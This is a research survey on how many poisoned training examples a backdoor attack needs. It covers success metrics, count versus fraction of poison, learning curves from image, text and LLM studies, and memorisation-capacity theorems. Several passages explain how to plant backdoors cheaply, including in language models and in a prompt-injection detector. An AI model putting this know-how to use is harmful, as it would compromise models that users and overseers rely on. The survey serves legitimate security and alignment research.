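# How Many Poisoned Examples a Backdoor Needs: Theorems and Measured Learning Curves

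## What a backdoor is and how its cost in poisoned examples is counted

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a patch of pixels in the corner of an image, a phrase in an email or a pair of glasses on a face. Without the trigger the model works normally, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything. An attacker can plant a backdoor without direct access to the model, by getting altered examples into its training data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrates backdoors in networks that recognise handwritten digits and street signs. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes one planted in a face-recognition system with about 50 altered examples among some 600,000. Researchers have since tried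 to work out how many such examples an attacker needs, what the number depends on, and why adding more soon stops helping.

### How a trigger becomes tied to a label

To build a spam filter, a developer collects thousands of emails, each labelled "spam" or "not spam". The filter is a mathematical function that turns an email into a probability for each label, using many adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function measures the filter's error, which is small when the filter gives the correct label a high probability and large when it gives that label a low one. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the average loss over the labelled emails. The developer doesn't specify which features of an email should matter, so any feature that helps predict the labels can influence the filter's output, even if it has nothing to do with spam.

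Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, use this filter to explain the attack. An attacker takes ordinary spam, adds a small meaningless mark such as an odd character, labels the messages "not spam" and gets these poisoned examples into the training set. Their wording is typical of spam, so the filter's loss on them stays high until training gives weight to the mark, the only thing that distinguishes them from other spam. The mark then outweighs the rest of the message, and the attacker can get new spam past the filter by including it. The filter still classifies mail without the mark as it did before.

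Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023), in *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, built a backdoored spam filter from a public collection of about 5,000 emails. Their trigger was a quotation at the end of the message, like those many people put under their signatures. They added it to a tenth of the spam in the training set and relabeled those emails as legitimate. The resulting filter let through all the test spam that carried the quotation, and a second filter, trained with a different quotation, let through 99.4%. Both classified 97.9% of ordinary mail correctly, slightly more than the same filters trained without poisoned examples.

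### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

That experiment yields the two numbers by which the field judges a backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The usual definition, which Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, write out formally, covers only inputs whose true class is not already the attacker's target:

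attack success rate = P( f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t )

Here x is an input, y is its true label, T adds the trigger, t is the target label, and f is the trained model.

The restriction matters because including legitimate mail can inflate the success rate. Roychoudhury and Veldanda also tested their triggers on unpoisoned filters, which correctly passed 99% of the legitimate emails carrying a quotation. Their test set held roughly 604 legitimate and 157 spam emails, so pooling the two kinds would give an unpoisoned filter an "attack success rate" of about 81%. On triggered spam alone, the unpoisoned filters let through 12% with one quotation and 25% with the other, perhaps because harmless text makes spam look a little more like normal mail. A reported success rate is therefore most informative alongside the result of the same test on an unpoisoned model.

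Papers define the attack success rate slightly differently. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts only inputs that the backdoored model classifies correctly without the trigger, so that ordinary mistakes are excluded. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate defences, defines the rate more loosely, as backdoor activations divided by triggered inputs. Small differences between papers' reported rates may come from these definitions alone.

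A backdoor needs both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy. A filter that passes all mail has a perfect attack success rate, but its clean accuracy on the test set above would be 79%, and its users would notice within a day. In Gu and colleagues' account of the attack, the user checks the model on held-out data and rejects it if accuracy falls below a required level. Too much poison can make the model fail that check. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) poisoned every training image of one class, and the model learned to recognise that class by the trigger alone and misclassified its images whenever the trigger was missing.

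High clean accuracy also separates backdoors from an older kind of poisoning, which aims to make a model worse in general. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this availability poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its example is a 2008 attack on spam filters in which the attacker's spam contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filters learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate mail. Routine accuracy checks usually catch such damage, but they do not catch a backdoor. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a comparison on small images of digits and clothing, backdoors succeeded on 97% to 100% of triggered inputs while clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

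### Clean labels, and training from scratch or fine-tuning

The spam attack above depends on false labels, which a person reading the poisoned emails would notice. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example keeps a label that a human would call correct, so the attacker could add the trigger only to legitimate mail. This is much harder. Tsipras and colleagues explain that if an example's content already predicts its label, the model can reach a low loss without the trigger, so training does little to make the model learn it.

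In their experiments on a standard set of 50,000 small images in ten classes, 75 poisoned images with changed labels were enough for a very effective backdoor. With the same kind of trigger on correctly labelled images, even 1,250 poisoned images pushed attack success above 50% for only one of the ten classes. For text, *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) reports complete success with fewer than 300 label-changed examples, compared with close to 3,000 for a simple clean-label attack. NIST still considers the clean-label attacker more realistic, because in many systems someone other than the data contributor assigns the labels.

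The stage of training matters too. Training from scratch starts from random parameters and uses the whole training set. Fine-tuning starts from an already trained model and adjusts it on a smaller set for a new task. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested one clean-label backdoor attack in both settings. When they trained only the last layer of an already trained network on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned, the attack worked about 10% of the time. When they trained networks from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, it worked less than 3% of the time. Poison made up 1% of the data in both cases.

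### Poison count and poison fraction

The amount of poisoned data an attack needs can be measured in two ways. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training set, and the poison fraction is that number divided by the total number of training examples. The choice between them matters when someone uses a small experiment to predict what will happen to a large model. Within a single experiment it hardly matters, because either figure can be calculated from the other once the size of the training set is known.

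Suppose that 100 poisoned emails among a filter's 10,000 training emails are enough to create a backdoor, a poison fraction of 1%. The developer then trains a new filter on 10 million emails. If the attack's success depends on the fraction, the attacker now needs 100,000 poisoned emails, a thousand times as many. If it depends on the count, the attacker still needs only 100, or 0.001% of the new set. In that case the larger dataset doesn't protect the filter, and it probably makes the attack easier, because a larger collection offers more places to slip in the same 100 emails.

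Until recently, most researchers studying language models assumed that a backdoor requires poisoning a certain fraction of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that this assumption implied risk would fall as models grew. Their experiments, in which 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tried, support the opposite forecast, that risk will rise. Manoj and Blum had already proved that in some settings an attack can succeed with a vanishingly small fraction of poisoned examples, so long as the number of them is large enough. Their analysis depends on a model's memorisation capacity, which is its spare room for memorising irrelevant data.

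A direct test has to vary both quantities, as *SilentCall* (2026) does for a language model that operates software tools. Its 161 fine-tuning runs combine 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples with 795 to 3,181 clean ones. No model fine-tuned on fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, even when almost half the data was poisoned, and success became common from about 1,000. The success rate showed no steady trend as the poisoned fraction increased.

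The number of poisoned examples does not always determine whether an attack succeeds. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned fraction at 1% while they enlarged the training set, so the count grew too. Success should have risen steadily if it depended only on the count, or stayed level if it depended only on the fraction. They found no consistent pattern across the attacks they tried, some of which used no trigger, and concluded that results from training sets of different sizes cannot be compared by percentage alone.

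A second weakness of fractions is that authors divide by different totals, so a percentage given without its denominator can be misread by a factor of ten. In the image experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, 300 poisoned images are 6% of one class and 0.6% of the whole set. The spam filter with "10%" poison had a tenth of its training spam poisoned, or about 2% of all training mail. When comparing poisoning rates, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) redefines the rate for clean-label attacks as a share of the target class.

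### Two kinds of curve

The attack success curve, which plots attack success rate against poison count or poison fraction, shows most directly how many poisoned examples an attack needs. Lelle (2026) measured one in unusual detail in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, using a small language model fine-tuned on 546 clean examples to flag prompt injections, which are inputs containing instructions meant to hijack an AI application. The backdoor stopped the model from flagging injections that began with a certain technical citation.

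| Poisoned examples | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 97% |
| 15 | 31% | 95% |
| 19 | 56% | 95% |
| 23 | 92% | 96% |
| 25 | 100% | 96% |
| 50 | 100% | 95% |

The rows for 15, 19 and 23 are averages over three training runs, and the others come from single runs. The trigger has no effect with up to 10 poisoned examples and begins to work at a threshold somewhere between 10 and 15. From 15 to 23, each further example raises the success rate by between seven and eight percentage points on average. The curve is flat from 25 onwards, even when the number of poisoned examples doubles. Clean accuracy barely changes throughout.

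Returns on such a curve increase around the threshold and diminish only in its upper part, where each further poisoned example raises attack success by less than the one before. The curve can also plateau below 100%. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports attack success close to 100% on film reviews at a poison fraction of 1% to 2%. On hate-speech data, the curve began to flatten beyond a fraction of 5%, and attack success was only about 60% at 10%.

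An average over runs can also hide differences between them. An average of 50% may mean that every model responds to the trigger half the time, or that half the models always respond and the rest never do. In the *SilentCall* experiments, the number of poisoned examples affected whether a model acquired the backdoor, but not how strong the backdoor was once acquired.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, plot something else under a similar name. They keep the set of poisoned examples fixed and change how much it weighs in training, which minimises

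loss on clean data + β × loss on poisoned data + a penalty on complexity

As β increases from 0 to 1, the poisoned examples go from having no influence to counting fully. The backdoor learning curve shows the model's loss on triggered test inputs, measured against the attacker's label, at each value of β. The loss falls as the model learns the backdoor, and an early, steep fall means the model learns the trigger easily.

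The two plots are not interchangeable. Halving the weight of 100 poisoned emails differs from deleting 50 of them because the filter still learns from the variety in all 100. Loss can also change when the attack success rate does not. If the filter's estimate of the probability that a marked spam email is legitimate rises from 10% to 40%, the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.9 on the usual logarithmic scale, but the filter still blocks the email and the attack success rate doesn't change. Counting yes-or-no decisions may therefore make a threshold look sharper than the underlying learning.

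### When a number of examples "suffices"

A claim about how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs is incomplete unless it specifies the target success rate, trigger, model and training procedure. In Lelle's data, the same system needed 15 examples for an effect distinguishable from noise, 19 for success about half the time, and 23 for success above 90%. Chen and colleagues and *SilentCall* also use the 90% threshold, but it is a convention.

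Changing the model affected Lelle's results more. With 5 poisoned examples, a larger model from the same family reached 58% success, while the smaller one was at zero. On the smaller model, a different trigger phrase lowered average success at 25 examples from 100% to 79%. In tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, one backdoor attack succeeded 69% of the time on the type of network its inventors had used and as little as 18% of the time on a more common design. Larger trigger patches worked better, and routine data augmentation (training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image) greatly weakened every attack they tried.

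Chen and colleagues used 50 poisoned examples for a trigger pattern that works on many different faces. With the same training data, 5 were enough when the trigger was a single chosen image and close variants of it.

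## Image classifiers: how attack success grows with the number of poisoned images

The first backdoor experiments on images reveal little about the minimum number of poisoned examples an attack needs, because the attacker had no reason to keep that number small. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a network. If the company is dishonest, it can add as many poisoned examples as the customer's accuracy check allows, because it controls the whole training process.

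One backdoor experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The researchers copied a random share of the images, added a bright pixel or a small pattern to the corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels and mixed them in with the originals. In one version, the false label was always the next digit up. The network trained on this data read more than 99% of triggered test images as the next digit up, and its error on ordinary digits was 0.48%, versus 0.50% for an unpoisoned network. In a second experiment, on 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs, the network mistook 90% to 94% of stop signs with a picture the size of a sticky note on them for speed-limit signs.

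The smallest poison fraction that Gu and colleagues reported for MNIST was 10%, or at least 6,000 images. The 2019 journal version of their paper plots the error at 10%, 33% and 50% poison. The error on triggered images was around 1% or less at all three, so the attack success curve had already flattened by the first point. By contrast, Tsipras and colleagues reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 75 poisoned images, only 0.15% of the training set.

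Chen and colleagues studied a much weaker attacker, who knows nothing about the model or the rest of the data and can only add images to the training set. The set held around 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and one of the triggers was a pair of purple sunglasses. With 57 poisoned images, about 0.01% of the set, the network identified around 90% of people wearing the sunglasses as the person the attacker had chosen. The test was stricter than usual, because a prediction counted only if the network gave it a probability above 85%.

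Other glasses worked far less well. In a variant where the training pictures showed the glasses only faintly, 57 pictures still gave over 90% success with the purple sunglasses but only 7% with large black-framed reading glasses. The black frames needed roughly ten times as many pictures to exceed 90%, and at 577 pictures every pair did. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

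The 0.01% figure depends on which total is used. Some people had many more pictures than others, so training drew 90 pictures per person in each pass through the data, or 115,470 in all. The 57 pictures are 0.05% of that total.

### Correct labels and captioned images

Both of these attacks use false labels. Tsipras and colleagues made correctly labelled poison work by slightly altering the photographs, so that the network found them harder to classify from their content but people still agreed with the labels. With 75 such images, attack success exceeded 50% for half of the ten classes, but the attack needed about 300 images when the trigger was much fainter.

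They also checked whether the network was using the trigger. When they removed it from the poisoned training images, the network's loss on those images stayed high throughout training. With the trigger in place, the loss was as low as on ordinary images, and often lower. The network had therefore learned to label these images mainly by the trigger.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes clean-label attacks as needing more poison and achieving less than false-label attacks. That is a fair comparison when the attacks are otherwise alike, but it doesn't always hold. *Narcissus* (2022) reports a clean-label attack with purpose-built images that make up 0.05% of the training set. That would be 25 images in a set the size of CIFAR-10, a third of the number in the false-label attack above.

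Attacks on models that learn from captioned images have worked with much smaller fractions of poisoned images. CLIP, the best-known example, has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Contrastive training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. To classify a photograph, the user compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest.

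In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained contrastive models on 3 million captioned images from the web. They added a small patch to some images and paired them with captions that described the target class. With 300 poisoned images, 0.01% of the data, the attack succeeded 50% of the time. Earlier clean-label attacks on ordinary classifiers typically needed to poison about 1% of the data.

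The contrastive attack is harder in one respect. Mislabeling an image for an ordinary classifier forces the network to connect that image with that label, but a contrastive model can also reduce its loss by moving only the caption's embedding, which doesn't help the attacker. Carlini and Terzis therefore varied the captions, so that changing the embedding of one image pattern would be simpler than changing the embeddings of many texts. They also point out that contrastive models overfit more than ordinary classifiers, which makes them easier to poison.

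The size of the dataset probably matters more than either effect. The 300 images achieved less than the 75 that worked on CIFAR-10, despite being four times as many. They make up a tiny fraction mainly because the training set is 60 times larger. A related experiment complicates this explanation. It used no trigger, and the attacker wanted the model to misclassify one particular picture. Three poisoned examples among 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, and 15 among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. Success fell even though the fraction stayed the same and the count rose, so neither measure alone explains the outcome. The two datasets also differ in content, so the comparison can't separate the effects of content and size.

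### What each doubling of the poison adds

Studies that use very different amounts of poison become easier to compare when each step along a curve is expressed as a gain per doubling:

gain per doubling = (new success rate − old success rate) / log₂(new poison count / old poison count)

For example, going from 230 to 577 images is 1.33 doublings, so a rise of 32 percentage points over that step is a gain of 24 points per doubling.

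The table applies this to four datasets. The face results come from Chen and colleagues, who blended a random pattern over the poisoned faces at 10% opacity, then tested each trained network with the pattern at 10%, 20% and 50% opacity. The CIFAR-10 results come from *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks* by Wu, Han and colleagues (2023), and are averages for randomly chosen images. The results for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, come from *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. For these two datasets, the table shows the paper's simplest model, logistic regression.

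| Dataset and test | Poisoned images | Poison fraction | Attack success | Gain per doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, pattern at 10% | 115 → 230 | 0.02% → 0.04% | 3.4% → 8.7% | 5.3 |
| | 230 → 577 | 0.04% → 0.10% | 8.7% → 28.0% | 14.5 |
| | 577 → 1,154 | 0.10% → 0.19% | 28.0% → 44.9% | 16.9 |
| Faces, pattern at 20% | 115 → 230 | 0.02% → 0.04% | 38.5% → 53.8% | 15.3 |
| | 230 → 577 | 0.04% → 0.10% | 53.8% → 85.9% | 24.2 |
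| | 577 → 1,154 | 0.10% → 0.19% | 85.9% → 95.6% | 9.7 |
| Faces, pattern at 50% | 115 → 230 | 0.02% → 0.04% | 68.9% → 96.7% | 27.9 |
| | 230 → 577 | 0.04% → 0.10% | 96.7% → 99.9% | 2.4 |
| | 577 → 1,154 | 0.10% → 0.19% | 99.9% → 100% | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35 → 45 | 0.07% → 0.09% | 85.7% → 90.9% | 14.4 |
| | 45 → 55 | 0.09% → 0.11% | 90.9% → 92.7% | 5.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 400 → 800 | 5% → 10% | 96.7% → 98.8% | 2.2 |
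| | 800 → 1,600 | 10% → 20% | 98.8% → 98.7% | −0.2 |
| MNIST | 400 → 800 | 5% → 10% | 98.6% → 98.9% | 0.3 |
| | 800 → 1,600 | 10% → 20% | 98.9% → 98.8% | about 0 |

In the middle of the range, doubling the number of poisoned images usually adds about 15 to 28 percentage points to attack success. Above roughly 96% success, it adds less than 3. The apparent slowdown on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence than the others because success varied by about 3 to 5 points between runs. The CIFAR-10 fractions given here are also a tenth of those in the published table. The table's decimal point is probably misplaced, because the charts of the same experiments start near 0.07%.

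The gain in attack success per additional image starts to fall before the gain per doubling does, because each doubling adds more images than the last. With the face pattern at 20%, the gain per doubling rises from 15 to 24 points before it drops, while the gain per additional image falls throughout, from 0.13 points to 0.09 and then 0.02. With the pattern at 50%, an additional image in the last step raises attack success by about a thousandth as much as one in the first step.

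For ImageNet-10, a set of 13,000 larger photographs in ten classes, Wu and colleagues report results only in a chart. Success lies between about 85% and 100% as the poison fraction rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, so doubling the fraction can add at most about 13 points. When the researchers selected images for their effect, success levelled off by 0.17% on CIFAR-10 (about 85 images) and by 0.95% on ImageNet-10 (about 120 images), so the counts were similar even though the fractions differed more than fivefold. On a collection of 3D scans of household objects, however, success levelled off only at about 9%, or more than 1,000 scans.

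The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST rows cover only the plateau. *Empirical Evaluation* tested no poison fraction below 5%, or 400 of the 8,000 images in each training set, and at 5% the attack success rate was already at least 96.7% for all three types of model. The results would look much the same whether the attack needed 300 poisoned images or 3, so they don't show the minimum.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, covers a wider range, from 0.1% to 10% poison. On CIFAR-10, success against undefended networks rose with the poison fraction for most of the twelve attacks. When the developer fine-tuned the network on a small set of clean images, success first rose with the fraction and then fell sharply. In one attack the researchers examined closely, the network poisoned at 5% classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before fine-tuning, while the one poisoned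 at 10% classified only 92% correctly. They suggest that fine-tuning changed the second network more because there were more errors to correct, and so removed more of the backdoor. Adding poison beyond the plateau may therefore weaken the attack if the developer fine-tunes the network.

### Which images carry the trigger

Most experiments add the trigger to randomly chosen images, but some images work better than others. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Wu and colleagues, 35 random images gave 86% success, while 35 selected ones gave 91% to 95%, depending on the training settings used in the selection. With 55 images, random choice gave 93% and selection 96% to 99%. Selecting 35 images therefore worked about as well as choosing 55 at random. Wu and colleagues also cite Xia and colleagues (2022), who reduced the number of poisoned images by 25% to 50% at a similar success rate.

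*BackdoorBench* found less benefit from selecting which images to poison. It compared random selection with three other methods on two datasets. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the choice of method made a clear difference, but random selection did better than two of the three alternatives. At 10%, most of the methods performed about equally. The paper concluded that finding a method reliably better than random selection was still an open problem.

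The benefit also depends on the trigger. *Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2025) tested existing selection methods with fainter triggers on ImageNet-10, keeping the poison fraction at 1%. When the trigger's strength was halved, attack success fell by more than 40 percentage points for two of these methods, including that of Wu and colleagues. In a test with a very faint trigger, a new selection method raised success from 49.5% to 57.5% without adding any images.

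Risk estimates based on a curve measured with randomly chosen images may therefore overstate how many poisoned images a careful attacker needs. The CIFAR-10 evidence suggests the overstatement is modest, since the attacker might still need half to three-quarters as many.

### Why the curve flattens

Part of the reason is that a success rate of 97% can rise by only three more points, however much the network continues to learn. In the face experiments, Chen and colleagues tested the same networks at several trigger strengths, which makes it possible to check whether learning has stopped. With the pattern at 50% opacity, going from 577 to 1,154 poisoned images raised success by 0.1 points. At 10% opacity, it raised success by 17 points. The additional images had strengthened the backdoor considerably, but success at 50% opacity was already too high to show it.

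*BackdoorBench* provides similar evidence: networks trained on more poison generally responded better to triggers that differed in position or strength from the training trigger. Neither study was designed to test the effect of the 100% limit, but together they show that additional poison can still have an effect when the attack success curve is flat.

Another explanation is that the trigger works on the easy inputs first, leaving images whose content it has trouble overriding. If so, the remaining failures should become harder to eliminate as poison increases. The face results are mixed. With the random pattern at 50%, each doubling of the poison removed about nine-tenths of the remaining failures, taking the failure rate from 31% to 3.3% and then to 0.13%, with no sign of a resistant group. With a cartoon cat as the trigger, the last doubling in one series reduced the failure rate only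 from 7% to 6%. The published figures don't include the spread between runs, so this stall could be chance.

Wei and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they measured attack success separately for each class of image. When overall success was 49.5%, several classes were below 30%, so the trigger worked less well on some kinds of image than on others. But when they poisoned a different set of images, success rose above 50% in every class, so at least some of the low success came from the choice of poisoned images and not from the test images. This is the only test so far of the idea that hard inputs cause the flattening, and it is a partial one.

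The remaining explanation is that a network learns little from later poisoned images because it has already learned the trigger from earlier ones. The way networks learn makes this likely. Wu and colleagues explain that, with the usual loss function, the adjustment an image causes depends on the gap between the network's predicted probabilities and the image's label. If the network gives a poisoned image's assigned label a probability of 50%, the gap is 0.5. Once it has learned the trigger and gives that label 99%, the gap is 0.01, and the image has about a fiftieth of the influence, other things being equal. Gu and colleagues also found that their MNIST networks had developed first-layer filters, or small pattern detectors, dedicated to the trigger. Such a filter works on any digit, so a network that already has one gains little from seeing the trigger on another.

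The savings from selecting images fit this account, since an attacker can drop a quarter to a half of randomly chosen poisoned images with little loss of success. They don't prove it, because some images may contribute little however few others there are. The *BackdoorBench* comparison is closer to a test. The choice of images mattered at 1% poison and hardly at all at 10%, as expected if a large random set already provides most of what a selected one would. But success was also nearer its upper limit at 10%, which would hide differences between the methods anyway. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would add the same image to a small poisoned set and to a large one and compare its effect, using a trigger faint enough to keep success well below 100%.

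## Memorisation capacity: a theorem on when a fixed number suffices

None of these image experiments enlarged the clean data while keeping the poisoned images the same, so they can't show whether a number that works on 50,000 images would still work on 50 million. Manoj and Blum answered this question with a proof for an idealised learner that always fits its training data as well as possible. A fixed number of poisoned examples is enough if some rule available to the learner treats inputs unlike any ordinary data as the attacker wants and is still right about ordinary data. If no such rule exists, no attack can succeed by their definition.

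### Fitting every example

The learner chooses from a fixed set of rules called a hypothesis class. For a spam filter, the class might contain every rule that gives each feature of an email a weight, adds up the weighted features and lets the email through if the total is above zero. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing a rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Manoj and Blum assume that one rule in the class, the true rule, labels everything correctly, so at least one rule makes no mistakes on clean training data. Many other rules may also make none, and the learner may return any of them.

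A rule that fits the training data can still fail on new data, and this risk grows with the flexibility of the class of rules it comes from. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) define it as the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that divide a sheet of paper with a straight line can label three points in a triangle in all eight possible ways, but they can't label any set of four points in every possible way. If the four points are the corners of a square, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension of these rules is therefore 3, and for linear rules with d features it is d + 1.

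Learning theory uses this number to say how much data is enough. Suppose that a developer wants an error rate of at most ε on new inputs and accepts a probability δ that an unlucky training sample will prevent it. Manoj (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, his doctoral thesis, explains that such a rule is "probably approximately correct", where δ governs the "probably" and ε the "approximately". The number of random examples that achieves this is of the order

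(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε

### What the attacker may do

Manoj and Blum's framework has two labels, each of which applies to at least 2% of ordinary inputs. The attacker knows the true rule and the distribution of ordinary data. The attacker picks a target label, then picks a trigger from a permitted set. The trigger must not change the true label. For example, a spam email is still spam with an odd character at the end. The attacker then adds the trigger to random inputs from the other class and gives them the target label, as in the spam attack.

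Every poisoned example therefore carries a false label, so the theorems do not cover clean-label attacks. They also do not account for any advantage an attacker gains by choosing especially effective examples, as Wu and colleagues did with images.

The attack has to meet two conditions, however much clean data the learner collects. First, some rule in the class must fit all the clean and poisoned examples, so that training ends with zero mistakes and the learner sees no sign of the attack. Second, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule the learner returns must give the target label to at least a fraction 1 − ε of new triggered inputs from the other class.

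### Counting the spare room

Suppose the true rule gives each input one of two labels, and some possible inputs never occur in ordinary data. Memorisation capacity is the largest number of separate regions of these unused inputs that classifiers in the class can label in any combination while still matching the true rule on ordinary data.

Formally, let D be the distribution of ordinary inputs, H the hypothesis class and h* the true rule. The memorisation capacity is the largest k for which there are k non-empty, non-overlapping sets of inputs X₁, …, Xₖ with the following property. For every choice of labels b₁, …, bₖ, some rule h in H satisfies

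h(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and P( h(x) = h*(x) ) = 1 for x drawn from D

The sets must have probability zero under D, because the hypothesis class can give them either label without making errors on ordinary data. To study an attack, Manoj and Blum count only sets formed by adding a permitted trigger to all the inputs outside the target class.

In a small example from Manoj and Blum's slides, each input consists of three bits, and the third bit is always 0 in ordinary data. The rules are decision lists, which are chains of if-then tests. Whatever the true rule is, the class also contains a rule that returns the target label if the third bit is 1 and otherwise applies the true rule. This second rule makes no mistakes on ordinary data, but setting the third bit to 1 always produces the target label.

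Memorisation capacity always lies between 0 and the VC dimension. If we pick one input from each of the k sets, the class can label these k inputs in every possible way. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which this is possible, so k can't exceed it. A class with only one rule has capacity 0, while linear rules through a single point can have a capacity equal to their VC dimension if all ordinary data sit at that point. The two measures can differ because only memorisation capacity depends on where the ordinary data lie.

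### The two theorems

If the capacity for the permitted triggers is at least 1, the attacker has a trigger that works, and on the order of (VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε poisoned examples suffice. This is the same formula as for ordinary learning, and the reason is in the proof.

A capacity of 1 means that some trigger moves inputs into a region that contains no clean inputs and that the class can label freely. At least one rule in the class then fits all the clean and poisoned examples. The learner minimises mistakes on these examples, so it must return a rule that makes none, though not necessarily the same one. The poisoned examples are a random sample of triggered inputs, all with the target label. If there are enough of them, the standard theorem implies that any rule in the class that fits them all will give the target label to nearly all new triggered inputs. By the same reasoning,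 the rule will also have high clean accuracy if there are enough clean examples.

A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label. The number of poisoned examples needed for each backdoor rises only slightly, because log(k/δ) replaces log(1/δ).

The second theorem is that no attack can succeed if the capacity for the permitted triggers is 0. Suppose an attack did succeed, at every level of accuracy the attacker might ask for. If ordinary data fall with positive probability p in the region that the triggered inputs occupy, then a rule that gives the target label to 95% of that region mislabels at least 0.95p of ordinary inputs, so its clean accuracy can't be arbitrarily high. Therefore p must be 0. But then the backdoored rule and the true rule agree on ordinary data and give this region opposite labels, so the capacity is at least 1, which contradicts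 the assumption that it is 0.

The theorem shows only that a perfect backdoor is impossible. If the triggered region contains 0.1% of ordinary data, a backdoor there need not lower clean accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, which most attackers would accept.

### Why more clean data doesn't help

Clean data offer no protection in this framework. They never include triggered inputs, so they contain no evidence against the backdoor. The learner also can't ignore the poisoned examples, however few there are, because it must choose a rule that makes no mistakes on the training data.

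The first reason fails if the trigger sometimes occurs naturally. Suppose one in 10,000 training emails is spam that already carries the attacker's mark. A million emails then include about 100 correctly labelled counterexamples, and a billion include about 100,000. If no rule in the class can tell these from the poisoned emails, the learner makes fewer mistakes by giving both groups the larger group's label. The attacker then needs to poison a fixed fraction of the data rather than a fixed number of emails.

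For triggers that never occur naturally, a linear classifier with 100 features shows what the formula implies. Its VC dimension is 101. With ε = δ = 0.05, which means 95% attack success with 95% probability, the count is

(101 + log 20) / 0.05 ≈ 2,080

times a constant that Manoj and Blum do not specify. The result is the same for a million clean examples or a billion, although the poison fraction falls from about 0.2% to 0.0002%. The usual textbook bound for a learner that may return any perfect fit also multiplies the VC dimension by log(1/ε), which would raise the figure to about 6,100, again times a constant.

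Changing one quantity at a time shows what the count is most sensitive to:

| Features | Guaranteed attack success | Probability of failure (δ) | Sufficient count, times a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.05 | 1,040 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.05 | 2,080 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.05 | 10,400 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.005 | 2,126 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.05 | 20,080 |

Making the attack ten times less likely to fail outright takes 46 more poisoned examples. The number of features matters much more, since ten times as many features require almost ten times as many poisoned examples. The formula also implies diminishing returns, because each doubling of the poisoned examples halves the upper bound on the failure rate. Raising the guaranteed success rate from 90% to 95% takes 1,040 more examples, and raising it from 95% to 97.5% takes another 2,080. Some measured curves improve faster, including the curve for the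 strongest random pattern in the face experiments of Chen and colleagues.

### Spare directions, and data that leave none

In a linear classifier, capacity can come from features that ordinary data doesn't use. Suppose that ten of a spam filter's 100 features are always zero in ordinary mail, and that the true rule scores every email between −5 and 5, with spam below zero. If the attacker's trigger changes one of the unused features, a rule can give that feature enough weight that the trigger adds 10 to the score. Ordinary mail scores as before because the feature is still zero, but spam with the trigger scores at least 5 and gets through.

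Each of the ten unused features can carry a separate trigger in this way. In general, if the data lie in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, the capacity is at least d − s. A spare dimension can also be a combination of features. For example, if two features always have equal values in ordinary mail, a trigger can use the difference between them.

An attacker may not need to know which directions are spare. Manoj and Blum prove that a trigger in a random direction works with high probability if d is at least of the order s log(s/δ) / γ², where γ is the margin, the distance between the true rule's boundary and the nearest ordinary input. With that many dimensions, a random direction lies almost entirely outside the subspace that the data occupy, and its component inside that subspace is too small to push an input across the true boundary.

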